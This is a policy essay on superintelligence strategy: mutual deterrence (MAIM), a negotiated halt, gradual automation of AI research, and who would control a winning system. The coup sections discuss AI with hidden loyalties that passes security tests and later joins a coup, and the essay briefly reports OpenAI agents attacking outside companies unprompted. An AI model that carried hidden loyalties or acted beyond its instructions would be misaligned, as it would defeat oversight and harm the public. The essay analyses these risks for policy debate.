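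The difference matters for MAIM because a president who wanted to avoid sabotage would first have to restrain companies that the government does not own. Beijing could not be sure whether a dangerous project was American policy or one company's decision. Abecassis thinks a frightened government might let its companies race because intervening could ruin its chance of winning.

Mazarr would replace the threats with reassurance. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse, hide and fortify their data centres so that an attack would achieve little. He thinks states that feel secure are less likely to strike first, as do Frelinger and Mueller, who want the AI ecosystem to withstand a crisis.

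Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving through many small, uneven steps, so that nobody gains a sudden advantage. If he is right, rivals have little reason to sabotage each other, and his approach is safer. But if recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of a few months into dominance, the fortifications he recommends would protect the project that rivals had most reason to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, fortified race would cause panic. Their objection is persuasive against hiding data centres, but less so against Mazarr's proposals for public assurances and better protection of power grids and other infrastructure.

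### What more capable AI hackers would change

AI systems have become much better at hacking since most of this debate took place. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a nation state. This trend strengthens Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that states could disrupt a rival's work without bombing it, although breaking into a network is easier than setting back an AI project for months.

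Rivals might lose their advantage in sabotage by the time they most needed it, because the country closest to superintelligence would probably have the best AI systems for defending its own networks and attacking others. Mazarr raises a more general version of this objection, warning that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could prevent them from striking at all. Rivals would therefore have to act early, when they knew least about the project.

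More capable AI hackers could also make accidents more likely. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies without being told to. During a crisis, a government might mistake a similar failure for deliberate sabotage and retaliate against an innocent country. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that deterrence can work when nobody can identify the saboteur, but avoiding an accidental war requires knowing who was responsible.

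Better AI hackers therefore make the threat of sabotage more credible and the standoff less stable, but they may do less to make the threat effective. In December 2025 Delaney estimated a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he put the chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months at 60 per cent. If they did, he put the chance that the United States would back down at 60 per cent as well. Multiplying these estimates gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of working. If better hacking raised the chance of a six-month delay to 80 per cent and changed nothing else, MAIM's chance of working would still be only about 34 per cent.

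## Does mutual deterrence amount to a halt?

AI development would continue even if the doubts about detection and escalation proved wrong and MAIM worked. In that case, rival powers would see each other's AI projects well enough and believe each other's threats, and no government would bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a standoff may postpone superintelligence, but that their measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". How close this comes to a halt depends on how near to superintelligence a state could get before its rivals acted.

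### What states could still build

Both statements can be true because rivals would sabotage only bids for strategic monopoly, above all a full-speed recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish a recursion from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. That research could continue, as could larger training runs, new commercial models and military uses such as drones. States would give up the fastest route to superintelligence but keep moving towards it by slower ones, so it would arrive later.

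A halt limits how capable AI may become, whereas MAIM mainly limits how far one state may get ahead. Delaney points out that superintelligence has no sharp threshold, and that China would probably keep its standing if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. Two powers advancing at the same pace would therefore have little reason to fear domination by each other, however capable their AI became. They would have a reason to stop only if they feared losing control of their systems.

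Delaney describes the policy version of MAIM as the United States and China slowly raising their capabilities together under a continuing threat of sabotage. That could satisfy someone who mainly fears a monopoly, but not someone who thinks any superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, because both countries would still be moving toward building one.

### How the rules would differ

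The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed plan for a negotiated halt, so it makes the best comparison:

| | A working MAIM regime | A negotiated halt |
|---|---|---|
| What states may not do | Bid for dominance, especially through a full-speed recursion | Train models above 10²⁴ FLOP or do research that leads towards superintelligence |
| Who decides that a state has crossed the line | Each rival, for itself | A council led by the United States and China, though each also makes its own assessment |
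| How they check | Espionage, then inspections if rivals agree to them | Chip tracking, monitored data centres, inspections, whistleblowers and espionage |
| How they enforce the rule | Sabotage, which may escalate to physical attack | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| How it ends | After some years, in a verified arrangement and eventually a joint recursion | When members agree that work on superintelligence can proceed safely |

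Mutual deterrence and a halt are most alike in how they are enforced. Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME article called on governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as Abecassis recalls in his essay for MIRI. Scher and colleagues describe the threat of force as "core" to the effectiveness of their proposed agreement. Advocates of a halt therefore cannot object to MAIM merely because it relies on threats.

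This similarity supports the view that deterrence is the first stage of a halt. Governments could start with the spies and hackers they already have, while neither Washington nor Beijing is ready to sign a halt. If they later used inspections to enforce the earlier line on concentrations of chips that Abecassis recommends, the result would closely resemble the draft agreement.

The largest difference is in who judges the threat. Under MAIM, a frightened government does so alone and may attack on suspicion. Under the draft, a state facing a complaint would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the council approved an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and it could face up to 20 such inspections a year. These steps would give its rivals other options to try before using force.

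They would help least in a dispute between the two great powers, because either could veto an inspection of its own sites. In an emergency, a member could also attack first and face the council's review afterwards. Under the draft, members should not retaliate against a proportionate attack, but a government that had just lost its best data centres might do so anyway.

### Automating research one step at a time

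A company that gradually automates its AI research shows how much a working MAIM regime might permit. Suppose AI does half the work now and all of it a few years later. Suppose also that AI does its share ten times as fast as people would, which matches the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks and colleagues expect from a full recursion. If *a* is the share of the work that AI does, research runs at this multiple of its pace without AI:

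1 ÷ [(1 − *a*) + *a*/10]

The division of labour in the table is invented, but the speeds follow from the formula:

| Share automated | What people still do | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Design experiments, check code and interpret results | 1.8 times |
| 70 per cent | Design experiments and interpret results | 2.7 times |
| 90 per cent | Choose research directions and approve large experiments | 5.3 times |
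| 95 per cent | Approve large experiments | 6.9 times |
| 99 per cent | Sign plans that AI systems have written | 9.2 times |
| 100 per cent | Nothing | 10 times |

If the company automates one percentage point at a time, no single step speeds up research by more than 9 per cent, so a foreign government would see no obvious moment when the recursion began. At 99 per cent automation, research would run at more than nine-tenths of the speed of a full recursion without being fully autonomous. The company could keep a few people to sign plans they had no time to read, and claim that its research had never become fully autonomous.

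Outsiders would also struggle to tell which row of the table the company had reached. METR thought Anthropic might be progressing at 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If AI caused all of that acceleration, the formula would give a share of automated research between about 26 and 74 per cent.

A rival could object when the company reached 80 per cent, but it would have to explain why 79 per cent had been acceptable. Its own companies might have reached 80 per cent too. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend vague limits, point out that people adjust their behaviour to laws that use words such as "reasonable" without exact definitions. They accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to deter anyone. An uneasy rival could begin with minor sabotage and do more if the company carried on, without having to prove that any particular step was decisive.

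Mutual deterrence might well discourage a sudden dash for full automation. It is less likely to stop a gradual advance, because each small step would bring an immediate commercial gain and only slightly raise the risk of sabotage.

The point at which rivals acted would determine how long MAIM postponed superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence would take 20 years of research at human speed, but only two with a full recursion. If the threat of sabotage held automation at 50 per cent, the research would take 11 years, but at 95 per cent it would take just under three. Deterrence could delay superintelligence by nine years or by less than one, depending on how rivals interpreted the same red line.

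Delaney's comparison of the outcomes shows why the length of the delay matters. He values a successful standoff by multiplying the chance of solving alignment in the extra time by the value of a future that the United States and China share. He values an American race by multiplying the chance of solving alignment without that time by the value of a future that the United States dominates. Suppose an American official considers a shared future three-quarters as good as an American-dominated one. If nine more years raised the chance of solving alignment from 50 to 80 per cent, the standoff would score 0.60 and the race 0.50. If a delay of less than a year raised it only to 55 per cent, the standoff would score 0.41, and the official would prefer to race even before considering the risk of war.

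A halt based on compute avoids much of this difficulty, because whether a training run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP does not depend on how much of the research AI has done. But an AI researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a drawback of precise rules: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. A compute limit would block many harmless models. A ban on recursion would target the danger directly, but nobody can say exactly where recursion starts. The researchers interviewed disagreed about whether red lines would work at all, and one warned that drawing them too early could hold back useful development.

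Gradual automation has also become a problem for the draft agreement. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence. Claude has since taken over most of the programming at Anthropic, so inspectors might now have to monitor how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones.

### Whether states would prepare to cross the line

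Even a government that never intended to start a recursion would have a reason to prepare for one. If a rival started one, a country that had automated 95 per cent of its research could follow quickly, while a country at 50 per cent would take much longer. Each government could call its preparations defensive, and its rivals could not reliably tell whether that was true.

A state can keep its uranium below weapons grade for years and still be close to a bomb, because enriching it to 60 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer. Abecassis sees a similar problem in MAIM, where the distance between acceptable uses of AI and a decisive advantage would be "extremely short". He argues that waiting until a state deploys systems capable of recursion means reacting as late as possible.

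A long standoff might also affect the kind of AI that states build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that each state would want systems that strongly favoured its own side and helped to police its rivals. If this made the systems more inclined to seek power, deterrence would gain time but increase the risk of losing control. The link is speculative, but it is a reason to doubt that every year of delay adds safety.

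States could also prepare to break out of a negotiated halt, since the draft would leave their chips working. But they would start from less capable models, and the council could tighten the controls. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres. Chips could also require regular permission from several governments to keep working, or governments could move important data centres to third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the agreement.

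Rivals could adopt the same controls under MAIM. Until they did, a working standoff would act more as a limit on the pace of AI development than as a halt, and each side would have good reason to move almost as fast as the limit allowed.

### How the standoff would end

Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to be temporary. They hope that AI will make countries richer, that governments will see more to gain from trade and that tensions will ease. During this period, states could begin a slow recursion under multilateral supervision, although the same process would justify sabotage if one state ran it alone at full speed. The states would tolerate very little risk and negotiate in advance how to share the benefits.

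The halt that Scher and colleagues propose could also end in an internationally monitored project, though they say leaders might first want to deal with other problems, including mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The plans differ mainly in what happens before the project starts. The halt would keep general-purpose models within fixed limits while alignment research continued, whereas MAIM would let them keep improving until a rival objected.

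States could reach the ending that Hendrycks and colleagues describe only if the standoff lasted long enough. Delaney gives MAIM about a 25 per cent chance of success, but he counts a six-month delay as a success, and a careful joint project might need years or decades. On his figures, the chance of reaching that ending through deterrence must therefore be lower than 25 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any deterrence regime to be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will keep changing what rivals have to watch.

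Growth would also have to make governments feel safer. It might do the opposite, because a richer country can buy more chips and weapons, and its rivals may fear falling behind. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they traded heavily with each other.

The supervisors would then need to know that the recursion was slow. They would have to control the chips it runs on, be able to stop it, and make sure that no member was secretly running a faster one. This would take most of the inspections that a halt requires, so governments that could safely begin a joint recursion could probably enforce a halt too. The governments would also need a way to measure the risk, which no one has yet, so the starting date would depend on progress in alignment research as well as on diplomacy.

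The United States and China are still far from détente. In a working paper for the Hoover Institution, Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" in June of an arms control agreement on AI between them, and their talks since then have produced no limit on training. Ferguson also describes a second race, among a handful of companies. Better relations between the two countries would not end that race, so each government would have to restrain its own companies before it could promise the other a slow recursion.

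## Who would control the winning system?

If the United States won the race, the superintelligence would take its orders from a particular person or group of Americans, perhaps the president, a company's executives or a few officials. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee keeps control of superintelligence. Better alignment would not solve the problem of who is in control, because an aligned system does what somebody intends, and that person may want to rule.

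### The president or the chief executive

Aschenbrenner would rather trust a government than a company with superintelligence. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that it will at first be the most powerful weapon, and that democracies decided long ago to put weapons under elected governments. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in final command of the nuclear arsenal. He also warns that the head of a private laboratory might be able to overthrow the American government without the employees' help, because AI would already have replaced most of them.

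He calls his argument "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who valued institutions that had proved themselves over time. American courts, laws and norms have restrained governments for more than two centuries. The armed forces could already seize power but have not. The special governance structures of AI laboratories, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means November 2023, when OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days.

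This is a good reason not to leave superintelligence to a chief executive, but a weaker reason to trust a president with it. Aschenbrenner lists generals' ability to refuse illegal orders as one of the checks. Yet the permanent dictatorship he fears in *Situational Awareness* rests on robotic soldiers and police "programmed to be perfectly obedient". An American president with such forces would have no generals who could refuse, and could do without officials just as a chief executive could do without employees.

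The other checks also need people to carry them out. A court can declare an order illegal, but the ruling only works if people obey it. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Obedient robots might have kept lawmakers out of the building, but many of the soldiers held back. The lawmakers got in and, within hours, voted to end martial law.

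*America's Superintelligence Project* acknowledges that traditional checks and balances were not designed for superintelligence, and recommends something like the nuclear chain of command so that nobody can use superintelligence unchecked. But a president alone can order a nuclear launch, so that chain of command mainly protects against misuse by everyone else. A president could also use AI to watch and arrest domestic opponents. Nuclear weapons are no help with that, so the nuclear chain of command has never had to protect Americans from a president's domestic use of them.

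Aschenbrenner hopes that allies would provide a further check, as Britain did under the Quebec Agreement. But Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, and two years later Britain gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb. An ally's veto does little to restrain a stronger partner that no longer needs the ally's help. Aschenbrenner admits that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the checks on his project would work.

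### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation. They argue that a very small group, perhaps one person, could use advanced AI to take over even an established democracy. Anyone who plans a coup today needs many other people to cooperate, and AI could replace those people. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

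| Source of power | Example | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is openly loyal to one leader | A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only the head of state | Rules for how governments may use AI, and systems that refuse to help with a coup |
| Hidden loyalties | A laboratory's leader builds military AI that passes its security tests and later joins a coup | Audits of AI systems, and several independent suppliers for critical ones |
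| Exclusive access | A few insiders keep the best AI for themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design | Access for several groups, and closer oversight of the leading projects |

Without any conspiracy, a government could replace its staff with openly loyal AI systems one department at a time and truthfully say that it was saving money. Hidden loyalties are harder to notice, and they could spread if AI systems that help build their successors pass them on.

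The conspirators would not need to control the whole army. Davidson and his co-authors point out that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way. This complicates the advice to use several suppliers. If each supplier has an independent 10 per cent chance of having built in a hidden loyalty, relying on one supplier means a 10 per cent chance that every system is compromised. With three suppliers, that chance falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised rises to 27 per cent. Using several suppliers is safer only if the uncompromised systems would act against the compromised ones.

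AI might refuse an illegal order more reliably than a frightened soldier, but it would help less against a leader who acted within the law or had enough support in the legislature to change it. Many of the safeguards also require powerful people to limit their own power. They would be easier to adopt early, while no leader can be sure of being the one who would benefit from their absence.

A race makes some safeguards harder to apply. Aschenbrenner wants secrecy to protect against Chinese spies, but it would also keep out most of the people who might discover that the model was loyal to someone inside the project.

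### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the American government fought over who should set the limits on military AI. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

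Amodei defended both limits in February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. Agencies can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be essential for defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and may choose another supplier.

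Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the Pentagon's technology, explained the department's position in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use* (2026). He said Congress had passed laws on surveillance and the department obeyed them, so it was "not democratic" for one company to add its own rules. He also argued for automation on practical grounds, saying a crew might have 90 seconds to shoot down a hypersonic missile.

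On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as a necessity. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. CBS News reported that a department memo dated March 6 set out the removal of Anthropic's AI from key systems, including those for nuclear weapons. Meanwhile the armed forces kept using the company's AI in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify targets, according to Fortune (2026).

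Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws and got opposite rulings. In August the California court ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism, though the department remained free to choose its suppliers. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would.

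Michael's position applies Aschenbrenner's chain-of-command argument to a real contract. It has the same strength, which is that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Its weakness is the word "lawful", because a government that promises to obey the law can still exploit any gaps in it, and Congress may take years to close them.

Anthropic had less power over the government than Hegseth's word "veto" suggests. The California court found that the company could not enforce its written limits technologically and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. It could only refuse to sell, and the department had other suppliers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei recalled that the Pentagon's deal with OpenAI was announced on the same day as the measures against Anthropic.

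The dispute was also about hidden loyalties. Michael worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", Fortune reported, and the Washington judges found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The California court also found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the department was running it, which rules out later tampering but not a loyalty trained in beforehand. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this. But until auditors can reliably detect hidden loyalties, a government has some reason to distrust every supplier, and citizens would have as much reason to distrust a government project.

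The California ruling, in which a judge found against the president and the defense secretary, gives Aschenbrenner's argument some support. But it came six months after the order it condemned. If AI made research ten times as fast, six months would bring five years of progress. The Washington court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It did not want to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A government racing to build superintelligence could claim similar urgency until the race was over.

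Amodei's plan would divide control among companies, outside evaluators and a regulator. But a company can use a model internally before releasing it, so the evaluators would have to monitor how executives used the model as well as how safe it was. The power to block releases would also let the government pressure companies it disliked. By June 2026, the government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

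### One project or several

Anthropic could survive its refusal, and the department could accept it, because the company had other customers and the department had other suppliers. A merged national project would remove both alternatives. Researchers who objected to an order could resign, but they would find no other American laboratory working at the same level.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson compared a single Western project with several. A single project would end the race among Western companies, but it might alarm China into racing harder. It would have fewer people and buildings to protect, but spies would try harder to get in. Hadshar and Davidson found the overall effect on racing and security unclear. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power, because it would have no Western competitor and would work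 closely with the American government.

Aschenbrenner objects that nobody restrains the government's nuclear weapons by letting companies keep their own arsenals. That is a fair point against independent private armies, but it does not apply to a government that owns its weapons and buys the AI for them from several companies, as Davidson and his co-authors recommend.

Competition among companies may not last either. If one laboratory started an intelligence explosion a few months before the rest, its unelected chief executive could control the only project that mattered. Several projects can usefully check one another while they are roughly equal, so the case for having several is strongest if progress is gradual. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, teams take more precautions when they have fewer competitors, which is a reason to merge them. Someone who fears an accident more than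 a coup could therefore reasonably prefer one project.

### Shared ownership

Several countries could own a single project together. Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill have proposed Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a model. When it began in 1964, members' votes were proportional to their investment. The American company Comsat held 61 per cent of the votes, but major decisions needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. Comsat could therefore block any decision and needed other members' support to pass a major one. Its share fell as more countries joined.

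Others have called for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory. CERN's member states pay according to their national income, but each has one vote. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. Equal votes would spread power more widely than Intelsat did, so Washington seems less likely to agree. A superintelligence project also could not publish all its results, because they would include the means to build weapons.

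Votes matter only if the members can enforce them. If the data centre were in Texas, American troops could take it over whatever the other members decided. For a halt, Scher and colleagues suggest chips that need regular permission from several governments to keep working. Such chips would stop working for a host country that seized them, at least until its engineers bypassed the lock.

Shared ownership also mostly protects governments from one another. A partner government might refuse to let a US president use the system against Americans, but it might agree in return for being allowed to use it against its own citizens. China would be outside a purely Western consortium and would have little reason to find it less threatening than an American project. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, the US-led satellite consortium, and helped set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

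### Power at home under deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues want several powers to have advanced AI and none to dominate. If deterrence worked, an American president or a Chinese leader could not use superintelligence to rule the world. But either might still use AI to rule their own country permanently. A rival would have little reason to risk war over robotic police that threatened only the other country's citizens, so deterrence could work between two permanent dictatorships.

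*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes spreading power within a country by giving each citizen control over a share of compute. People now have some influence over governments and employers because both need their work. If AI does the work, a share of compute might preserve some of that influence, and people could rent their shares out for income.

Russia tried to spread ownership in a similar way in 1992, when it gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few rich buyers took control. A rule against permanent sales could prevent some of this. It would be harder to protect the chips themselves, which would still sit in data centres that a government could seize or disconnect. Citizens would also need access to a good model, because millions of people with older models and half the country's chips could not compete with one coordinated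 project that had the best model and the other half.

### Who would enforce a halt

A halt would prevent anyone from controlling a superintelligence, but somebody would have to enforce it. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the governments of the United States and China would be the main enforcers. Only those two countries could veto action against themselves. The UN Security Council is similar, but five permanent members hold a veto there.

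The inspections would also give governments more power over their own citizens. An official could use a search for secret AI work as an excuse to harass a political opponent or inspect a newspaper's computers. Ordinary courts could deal with many of these abuses, because judges would have time to act and the inspectors would be human. Inspecting data centres would also give a government much less power than commanding the superintelligence Aschenbrenner wants to build.

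The halt would limit training but leave existing models in use, and these may already be good enough for the surveillance that worried Amodei. Governments would need separate rules for how they use AI at home, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing is unlikely to include them.

Somebody would also have to own the internationally monitored project that might end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders deal with the concentration of power before starting the project. Leaders would have years to design shared controls, which is more time than any government would have in a race. But the two governments that had run the inspections would already hold most of the chips and vetoes, and other countries would have to persuade them to share.

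## What the United States government has adopted

The United States has announced no government project to build superintelligence, though since November 2024 its officials have used much of the language of such a project. Aschenbrenner's project would have AGI or superintelligence as its stated goal, public funding, government control of the laboratories and a large alignment programme. No policy the government has adopted so far combines all four.

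### The commission that recommended a race

The idea reached Congress through the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study what trade with China means for national security. Five months after Aschenbrenner released his essays, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

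Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. Neither measure concerned alignment.

The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The addition comes close to describing superintelligence, so Congress would have been funding something more dangerous than the name AGI suggests.

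The commission found that China was advancing quickly but having "mixed success" in AI. The United States led in advanced chips, total compute and models, while each country had some advantages in data. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but the commission's evidence did not show that China was racing. The full 793-page report mentions AGI only where it recommends the programme.

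The recommendation relied more on a general argument about being first. In the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission argued that a lead in certain technologies would tip the balance of power. Even if that is true of AGI, a country that is already ahead could use its lead to be careful.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This is a good reason to watch China closely. Its weakness as a reason to race is that no evidence could count against it, because a lack of alarming intelligence would never be reassuring.

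When Axios asked Kuiken about loss of control, he answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." He also said there were risks to confront along the way. His preference for American democracy is relevant to who should own AGI, but not to whether the owner could control it.

Kuiken expected the government to work through contracts, and pointed out that the original Manhattan Project had too. DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, but the government owned the plant and decided what it made. A contract to buy AGI from OpenAI or Google would not by itself give officials that kind of control.

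### From Stargate to the Genesis Mission

On January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration, Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI, half the cost of the single data centre that Aschenbrenner expected to win the race. OpenAI said it wanted to build AGI, but the money was private and the government got no control over the work. Trump offered to use emergency powers to speed up the construction of power plants.

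Stargate also departed from Aschenbrenner's advice not to put the most important data centres in Middle Eastern dictatorships, which he warned might seize them or copy the weights. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, was one of Stargate's first investors, and in May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi.

Chris Wright, the energy secretary, began comparing AI to the Manhattan Project within weeks of taking office. In May 2025 his department called AI "the next Manhattan Project" on social media and promised that the United States would win. The comparison was natural for the department because its national laboratories grew out of the original project, but the department had no new programme to build AGI.

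The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The plan's aim was global dominance in AI, in markets and technical standards as well as military strength, and it set no target for reaching AGI. Much of it was industrial policy, including faster permits for data centres and help for companies that export American AI. A bipartisan House task force had already made many similar recommendations in December 2024, such as more computing power for researchers and better evaluations of AI, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026).

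The Action Plan included the beginnings of an alignment programme. It recommended that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead work on understanding how AI models work internally, controlling them and making them harder to trick. The plan gave this work no budget, whereas Aschenbrenner wants alignment to get a large share of the laboratories' compute.

In the November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, Trump compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, places America in a "race for global technology dominance". It gives the Department of Energy the narrower task of connecting its supercomputers, scientific data and AI agents in one system for researchers. TRT World reported that the department had 90 days to list the available computing resources and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models.

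In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of public investment in Genesis, but Stargate's backers had promised over 1,500 times as much. The government also directs the national laboratories that take part, though these do not build the leading AI models. Genesis is meant to speed up science in fields such as nuclear fusion and new materials. That work could eventually produce some of the military inventions Aschenbrenner expects, but Genesis is not a programme to automate AI research.

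### Selling chips to China

A government that expected a lead of a few months to decide the future would be reluctant to sell its rival the means to catch up. American policy on chips has changed direction repeatedly:

- **April 2025:** The government blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export controls.
- **July and August 2025:** It agreed to allow the sales again, and Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue.
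- **December 2025:** Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw processing power, if the government received 25 per cent.
- **January 2026:** The Commerce Department set the conditions for H200 licences.
- **November 2026:** Washington announced tighter restrictions on AI chips.

Taking a share of the revenue from chip sales to China makes sense if chips are mainly a valuable export, but not if they could give China superintelligence, since no payment would compensate for that. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and slow Huawei's growth. That argument holds only if the competition lasts long enough for market share to matter. China's reluctance to buy the H200 limited the damage to the American lead, but Washington had already accepted the risk by agreeing to the sales.

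### Early access and a forced withdrawal

By June 2026 the government was more worried about what American models could do. That month Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is largely about cybersecurity. It creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can work with the government to find and fix software flaws. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order, agencies must prioritize defending the government's national security, military and civilian systems.

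The order also calls for a framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models before their release. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, companies would take part voluntarily, the period could last up to 30 days, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the arrangement less exactly, as 30 days in which only the government may use a model.

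The framework soon looked less voluntary. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what standard a model has to meet.

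The government has therefore shown that it can stop a laboratory from selling a model without owning the laboratory. Aschenbrenner's project would need much more power, including control over what the laboratory trains, who may work there and how it guards the weights. Early access is also a poor safeguard against an intelligence explosion, which could begin long before a company released anything. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 does its research inside OpenBrain without being sold to customers.

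The US government has also drawn closer to the companies. In May the Department of War announced agreements with eight of them to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a directive about AI in national security. Under an older scheme, the US Tech Force, nearly 30 companies can place about 1,000 employees in federal departments for two years each to help the government use technology, heise online reports. In Aschenbrenner's plan, researchers would instead move to a secure government site to build superintelligence.

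Trump also said in June that his team would "look into" having AI companies give the American public a stake, and officials had reportedly held preliminary talks about buying shares, according to Research & Development World. A small shareholding would give the public part of the profits but little say over research, while a controlling stake would come much closer to the national project.

### Self-policing under a new name

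A further response to the failures at OpenAI and other companies came on September 29, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with Trump that he called "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord makes self-regulation Washington's response to the most alarming AI safety failures yet. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

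The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) sets out:

1. Controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports.

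Alignment thus appears in an agreement signed by the president, but the companies do the work and choose the auditors. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Until some exist, a company that broke its promises would mainly risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure. After the withdrawals in June, his displeasure may be some deterrent.

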